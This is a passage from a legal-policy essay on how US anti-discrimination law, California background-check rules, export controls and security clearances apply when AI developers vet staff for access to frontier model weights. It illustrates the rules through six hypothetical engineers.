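The law behind the settlement is section 1324b of title 8 of the US Code, part of the Immigration and Nationality Act. It bars employers with more than three employees from discriminating in hiring, recruitment or dismissal on the basis of national origin or, for "protected individuals", citizenship status.

According to the Justice Department's *Understanding the Immigration and Nationality Act’s Anti-Discrimination Provision*, protected individuals are citizens, refugees, people with asylum and "recent" permanent residents. A permanent resident can lose this protection by failing to apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible. A Chinese engineer who has held a green card for 15 years may therefore be exempt from the deemed-export rule but have no claim under section 1324b if a company prefers to hire a citizen.

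This section does not protect visa holders from citizenship-status discrimination either. A company would not breach it by choosing an American over a Chinese engineer on a work visa because of her immigration status. If the company readily hired Canadians on the same visa, its decision would look much more like national-origin discrimination, although a real licensing problem with China could explain the difference.

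The department's guide defines citizenship status to include a person's "current or prior immigration status". A company that dismissed a naturalised American because she used to be a Chinese citizen, or because she first came on a student visa, could therefore face a complaint.

Section 1324b leaves national-origin claims against larger employers to Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers companies with at least 15 employees, including every frontier developer. Title VII applies to pay, promotion and assignments as well as hiring and firing. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an employee who challenges a transfer under Title VII needs to show only some harm to the terms of her job, not significant harm. An engineer who kept her salary but lost access to her company's newest model could probably meet that test.

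### National-security exceptions

Both laws make exceptions for some security requirements. Title VII lets an employer reject or dismiss someone who has not met a national-security requirement for the job or for entering the workplace, provided the requirement comes from a security programme under a federal statute or executive order. This exception fits a contractor that takes an engineer off classified work because the government denied her a clearance.

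An AI company cannot create a national-security programme through its own vetting policy, even if it sincerely believes that its weights matter as much as a military secret. Copying SEAD 4 word for word would not help, because the directive has legal force only for the government positions and access it covers.

It is harder to say whether the exception would cover vetting under NSPM-11. Government agencies would provide the help, and the president ordered them to form the partnerships. But companies' participation is voluntary, the memorandum sets no standard that any employee must meet, and it is not formally an executive order. A company that relied on the exception to dismiss an engineer on an agency's advice would therefore be taking a considerable legal risk.

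Section 1324b has a similar limit. An employer may discriminate by citizenship status when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. The Justice Department says such requirements are rare and do not apply to "the vast majority of jobs". A classified contract can justify hiring only citizens for the posts that need clearances, but not for the company's commercial research.

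If Congress or a regulator followed the model of the nuclear rules and required companies to investigate everyone who can copy frontier weights, an employer that turned someone away for failing the investigation would have a much better claim to the Title VII exception. The president could also impose this requirement by executive order, although the order would need some legal basis for binding private companies. California's main employment discrimination law makes a similar allowance for federal or state security regulations, so a federal requirement would help employers there too.

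### Background checks in California

Most frontier developers are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act regulates background reports by outside firms. Before ordering a report on a job applicant, an employer must normally tell the applicant the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. These requirements make foreign-influence checks difficult, according to Just Security. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that companies should not have to share a counterintelligence assessment with the person it describes.

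His concern is reasonable where a report would reveal a source or warn a real spy. But most reports will describe innocent people, and some will contain mistakes. A firm that searches Chinese records for a common name could easily attribute another person's company or Party membership to the applicant, who may be the only one able to correct the error. The act also relaxes its notice rules when an employer already suspects wrongdoing, so a company investigating something like Alfozan's alleged recording device would have more freedom than one doing routine checks.

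Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the federal government could avoid the problem by doing the vetting itself, keeping the sensitive information and giving the company only a recommendation about access. They also suggest that Congress could override the state's procedural rules for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs and leave the state's other protections in place.

If an agency advised against giving a naturalised engineer access but gave no reasons, her manager could not tell whether she had taken money from a foreign intelligence service or had a mother in Shanghai. The company would still be responsible under Title VII for acting on the recommendation, and might have to defend a decision it could not explain. Any law that overrides the California rules could give her the statement of reasons and the hearing that clearance applicants ordinarily get.

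### Guideline B factors without a clearance

A company can probably ask a naturalised employee whose job requires no clearance Guideline B questions, provided that it asks everyone in the same job. It has much less freedom in how it uses the answers. *Egan* would not protect the company, because under that case courts defer to the government's own clearance decisions.

Sending the questionnaire only to naturalised staff would be very hard to defend. Nearly all of them are foreign-born, so the policy would divide Americans by origin much as the Pentagon's checks on MAVNI soldiers did. Judge Zilly decided the case about those checks under the Constitution, which does not bind private companies, but Title VII forbids them to treat employees worse because of national origin.

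Questions about conduct carry the least risk. A company can ask every engineer who handles weights to disclose outside jobs, payments from abroad and approaches by foreign officials, and it can dismiss anyone who lies. These questions correspond to several Guideline B conditions and cover the behaviour in Ding's case. They also concern conduct for which an engineer is responsible, unlike where her parents live.

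Counting an employee's relatives against them is far riskier. Suppose a company refuses a naturalised engineer a job with access to model weights because her parents live in Shanghai, and gives it to an equally qualified colleague whose parents live in Ohio. The company could argue that it considered where her parents live, not where she was born, and would also have refused an Ohio-born man with in-laws in Shanghai. But under long-standing guidelines from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces Title VII, marriage to or association with people of a particular national origin can be the basis for a claim. The engineer could also argue that the company was using her parents as a stand-in for her own origin.

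Even if a court accepted that the rule was neutral, she could show that it excluded people of Chinese origin far more often than others. The company would then have to prove that the rule was job-related and consistent with business necessity. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but employees can still sue.

The company could make a serious argument that the stakes are high, since a single stolen copy of the weights could be enormously damaging. Its evidence about the risk from employees' relatives would be much weaker, given the gaps in Herbig's study of American spies. A judge might accept a careful review of a dozen people who can copy the weights but reject the same review for a thousand programmers. The outcome is hard to predict, partly because no other industry has had to defend a secret quite like this one without government classification.

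A company would weaken its case by copying the clearance system's burden of proof. A private employer that resolved every doubt against the employee, as DOHA judges do, would in effect presume that engineers with Chinese relatives were unsuitable, and its own policy would be evidence against it.

The engineer could also win by showing that another measure would meet the company's need with less effect on people of her origin, and that the company had refused to adopt it. The company could require two people to approve any copy of the weights, limit how quickly data can leave its servers, and log every attempt to move the weights. Nevo recommends such protections against insiders, along with clear procedures for AI staff to contact the government if someone threatens them. If Chinese officials visited an engineer's father, she would then know whom to call and would have less reason to fear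 losing her job for reporting the visit.

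## Six people under both sets of rules

Before an AI company does any vetting of its own, federal rules determine which of its engineers need an export licence and which it may put forward for classified work. Suppose six equally qualified engineers apply for the same job at an American developer in California. The job would let them open and copy the weights of an unreleased model. Nobody suspects any of them of wrongdoing.

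Commerce abandoned its 2025 control on model weights without enforcing it, so today none of the six would ordinarily need a licence to access them. The EAR column below therefore assumes that Commerce has listed weights again, with a licence requirement that covers China and applies to staff inside the United States. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the 2025 version exempted permanent employees of American developers, so a future control might not apply to staff.

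The ITAR column assumes the work also reveals military technical data. The clearance column assumes the company has a classified contract and would sponsor anyone it could. The last column assumes all six were Anthropic employees on 12 June 2026, the day the order arrived.

| Applicant | EAR, if weights are controlled | ITAR | Security clearance | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Wei, a Chinese citizen on a work visa, with no family left in China | Licence for China | Licence for China, normally refused | Not eligible | Licence |
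| 2. Lan, a Chinese citizen with a green card and parents in Shanghai | No licence | No licence | Not eligible | No licence |
| 3. Jing, a naturalised citizen with parents in Shanghai and a brother at a Chinese state university | No licence | No licence | Eligible, but refusal likely | No licence |
| 4. Sarah, a US-born citizen married to an Iranian citizen | No licence | No licence | Eligible, with a heavy burden | No licence |
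| 5. David, a British citizen on a work visa, born in China | Licence only if the control covers Britain | Licence for Britain, and for China if he was ever a Chinese citizen | Not eligible; limited access possible | Licence |
| 6. Pavel, a Russian citizen with asylum | No licence | No licence | Not eligible | No licence |

### How each result comes about

Wei needs a licence under every set of export rules, although he has no relatives in China for anyone to threaten. BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) require a separate application for each person, and BIS returns without action any application that names more than one. The company would have to send Wei's passport, visa and work authorisation, along with a CV giving his place of birth, every citizenship he holds, and his education, jobs, research and military service. It would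 have to explain any gaps. The guidelines also call for ties to the United States, such as family and property, but have no heading for relatives abroad. The company could use an optional section for special considerations to mention that Wei has none.

Wei's chances under the ITAR are poor, because the government has a policy of refusing licences for Chinese nationals. He cannot hold a clearance, and a limited access authorisation would be of almost no use to him, since it covers only what the United States would release to China. The June order barred him from both models without a licence. The letter of 26 June, as quoted by Axios, then allowed "Anthropic's foreign national employees" to use Mythos, so for the next four days his access would have depended on whether he had started the job or was still a candidate.

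Lan's green card exempts her from the deemed-export rules and the June order. It does not make her eligible for a clearance, so no adjudicator will ask about her parents either. People easily misunderstood her position in June. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* said that Anthropic had shut out a leading researcher because he was not American, but the article explained that the researcher, Andrej Karpathy, had a green card and was exempt. Anthropic would not confirm details about individual staff.

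Jing may see everything the company may show any other American, but her clearance case would be harder than that of the mechanical engineer who lost in July 2026. The engineer's parents in China were retired, while Jing's brother is paid by a Chinese state institution, which makes it harder to argue under condition 8(a) that the brother's position creates no conflict. His job there would matter, since a lecturer in classical poetry is a less obvious channel for technology than a professor of computer science. Under export law, if his university is on the Entity List and Jing emails him some ordinary training code for his opinion, she has probably made an export that needs a licence.

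Sarah needs no licence for her own work. If the company sponsors her for a clearance, she will still face the foreign-influence inquiry, even though she was born in Ohio. An adjudicator would consider the husband she lives with, presume that she cares about his parents, and apply the very heavy burden if they live in Iran. She may find it easier than Jing to show deep American ties because she has had them all her life, but Guideline B gives no formal credit for being born in the country.

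Talking to her husband about work is a separate problem. BIS lists oral and written exchanges as ways of releasing technology and makes no exception for spouses. If he is in California on a visa and Sarah explains a controlled chip design to him over dinner, she makes a deemed export to Iran. Complaining about her manager is not a release, because it reveals no technology. A control on weights alone would hardly affect their conversation, because a model has billions of weights, too many to recite. It would, however, cover her copying the file to a computer they share and opening it for him. If he has a green card, he is not a foreign person and neither act is a deemed export, though a clearance adjudicator would still want to know about him.

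Under the EAR, David is British by BIS's published test, and his place of birth matters only if the company has to apply for a licence, when it would appear on his CV. An employer could more easily make a mistake under the ITAR, because the University of Pittsburgh's *Deemed Exports* tells its researchers that the State Department looks at country of birth, while *22 C.F.R. § 120.50* counts only citizenship and permanent residency. If David was born in Beijing to British parents and never had Chinese citizenship, showing him technical data is an export only to Britain. If he was Chinese until he naturalised in Britain at 30, it is also an export to China, and the company will probably not get its licence.

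David cannot hold an American clearance, but he could in principle receive a limited access authorisation for information that the United States shares with Britain. The June order made none of these distinctions and put him in the same position as Wei.

Pavel is a "protected individual", so the deemed-export rules treat him like a citizen. He would also have been outside the June order. BIS's guidelines state that deemed-export licence requirements do not apply to protected individuals, although the Harvard Law Review essay on the order describes foreign persons as people who are neither citizens nor lawful residents, which might seem to include him. He could not have relied on this exemption while his asylum claim was pending. Asylum also lets him work without an employer's sponsorship, so the company does not have to make the export declaration that an H-1B petition for Wei or David would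 require. Pavel cannot hold a clearance until he becomes a citizen, and limited access would be no use to him because it would cover only what the US government would release to Russia.

### Wei and Lan

None of the six faces both tests in full. Export officials might review Wei and David, and clearance adjudicators might review Jing and Sarah. Nobody in government reviews Lan or Pavel for either purpose. Limited access authorisations are the only real overlap between the two regimes, and few people receive them.

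Wei and Lan, both Chinese citizens, show how far legal status can differ from exposure to pressure. A Chinese official who wanted the weights could put pressure on Lan through her parents in Shanghai, whereas Wei has no parents or siblings there. Yet the company needs a licence to show the weights to Wei and can give them to Lan without one.

The clearance system does not correct this, even though adjudicators would regard Lan's parents as a serious concern. It excludes both engineers because they aren't citizens, before anyone considers their families. If Lan becomes a citizen and her employer sponsors her for a clearance, she will have to answer questions about her parents for the first time. By then she will have lived in the United States for years and sworn an oath to it, and a foreign government will be able to reach her parents as easily as when she had a green card.

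Wei has some exposure himself. He may have friends in China or want to go back one day. He also depends on the Chinese government for his passport, and BIS requires a current one with his licence application, so a consulate could hold up his work in California by delaying the renewal. A reviewer who looked only for vulnerable relatives would miss that, and could learn nothing about his loyalties from his visa alone. Having no family in China also does not make Wei unlikely to steal for money, which has motivated more of the known spies of recent decades than threats have.

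The export rules treat the two engineers differently because of their immigration status, and there are fair reasons to do so for ordinary technology, which thousands of engineers may need to see. Permanent residence usually follows some government screening and suggests that a person intends to stay. It is also easy to verify, so a company can apply the rule without investigating anyone's family. These reasons are less convincing for a file that only a few dozen people can copy, because a company or an agency could examine each of those people properly.

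### When officials look again

Jing and Sarah would face continuous vetting and reporting duties for as long as they held clearances. If Sarah had married after receiving hers, the marriage could have led to a new review of her eligibility.

Deemed-export licences require a much narrower yearly check. Under BIS's standard conditions, Wei's employer reports each year on whether his immigration or employment status has changed. If he has left, the company must give the reason, if known, including whether he has joined another organisation in the United States or abroad. The licence remains valid only while he has a valid visa and permission to work. BIS complains that companies often report "no change" when one of the employee's documents would have expired, which suggests that many treat the report as a formality.

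The standard conditions do not require a report if Wei marries the daughter of a Chinese general. If he gets a green card, he no longer needs the licence, regardless of the marriage. The company uploads a copy of the card, and BIS stops asking for reports.

If Jing's parents moved to California and became permanent residents, her exposure to foreign influence would fall and her clearance case would improve greatly. The same move by a visa holder's parents would not change his licence requirement, although the company could mention it among his American ties.

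The June order had no schedule for reviewing individuals and applied until Commerce changed its position on the two models. According to an article on foreign AI staff carried by Homeland Security News Wire, the eventual settlement covered only those models and left Commerce free to act against later ones. An engineer like David could therefore pass every check his employer makes and still lose access to the next model because of a letter about that model's capabilities.

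### Who has to prove what

In a clearance case, Jing would have to persuade the judge that she should have access despite her family in China, and any doubt would count against her.

BIS's stated policy is more generous. It will approve a deemed-export application if there is no unacceptable risk that the technology will reach unauthorised users or uses, and if the company accepts the conditions. Doubt about Wei need not lead to a denial, because the risk has to be unacceptable and not merely possible. But in practice BIS also considers its licensing policy for the particular technology. If Commerce adopted a presumption of denial for weights going to China, Wei's clean record and lack of Chinese relatives might make very little difference.

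The company has to make the case for him by describing what he will do with the technology, where he will work and how it will keep other unauthorised staff away. A developer with experienced export lawyers can do this better than a start-up, so two equally trustworthy engineers may get different results because of who employs them. Clearance applicants also need a sponsor, but they answer questions themselves once the process starts.

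The company only has to establish Lan's and Pavel's status, and the government does not have to show that either is safe. For everyone else, the June order placed the burden on Anthropic, which had to apply for a licence before letting Wei or David use the models, even though Commerce had alleged nothing about either man.

### What the person learns and can contest

Jing would ordinarily get a statement of reasons, a hearing and an appeal, unless the agency withheld them on national-security grounds, as the Energy Department did with Abdel Moniem El-Ganayni.

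Wei would learn less. If BIS approved the licence, the conditions would require him to certify in writing that he understood them and would not pass the technology on without authorisation. He would know what he could see, but not necessarily what officials had thought of his CV. If BIS intended to refuse, it would notify the company, as the licence applicant. The company would then have 20 days under the EAR to respond, and could later appeal to the under secretary who heads BIS. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most of Commerce's licensing work from the statute people usually use to challenge federal agencies in court.

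Wei would depend on his employer at each of these stages. If the company decided that an appeal would annoy its regulator, or gave the job to Lan instead, he would have no practical way to contest the government's view of him and might never learn that it had one.

Is-informed letters give employees even less information because, as Just Security explains, the government does not publish them. The June letter became public only after Bloomberg obtained a copy. Lutnick explained how Anthropic could apply for a licence but not why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. IBTimes UK, citing a source who spoke to *Fortune*, reported that the company had 90 minutes to comply. An engineer in David's position could not have asked for a hearing, because the decision concerned two models and a class of people rather than him individually.

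Jing has better procedural protections than Lan but may not get a better outcome. She can call witnesses, read the evidence and appeal, and still lose because her parents live in Shanghai, while Lan, who has no procedure at all, gets the model weights.

### What each test misses

The deemed-export rule would let four of the six see the weights without any inquiry, including everyone in the table with known close family in a hostile country. It would stop Wei, who has none, until BIS had reviewed him. The rule is better at the more modest task of keeping technology from reaching a country through people who may soon return there. A visa holder is probably more likely to leave than a permanent resident, and once he leaves, the company has little control over how he uses what he remembers.

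Clearance adjudicators ask questions that export officials don't, but only about citizens and only when the work requires a clearance. If the company has no classified contract, Jing and Sarah can copy the weights without filling in a questionnaire. If it has one, adjudicators may refuse Jing a clearance, which would keep her off the classified part of the project while she continues to handle the same model on the commercial side. The refusal would protect the government's test results, for example, but would not change her access to the weights.

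The June order was broader than an ordinary deemed-export control because it applied regardless of destination, so it stopped David as well as Wei. It still did not stop Lan, Jing, Sarah or Pavel. Mayer Brown warned that a broad reading of the letter could cover foreign staff who develop or maintain AI infrastructure at other companies, inside or outside the United States. That reading would extend the order to many more people like David, but not to anyone like Lan.

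Pavel is the hardest of the six to assess. His asylum means the government accepted his fear of persecution in Russia, which is some evidence that he would not willingly help Moscow. It may also mean that the Russian authorities know who he is and have reason to pressure any relatives he left behind. An adjudicator could weigh these possibilities using evidence about his family and what he did before he fled. The present rules don't require anyone to do so until he becomes a citizen and applies for classified work.
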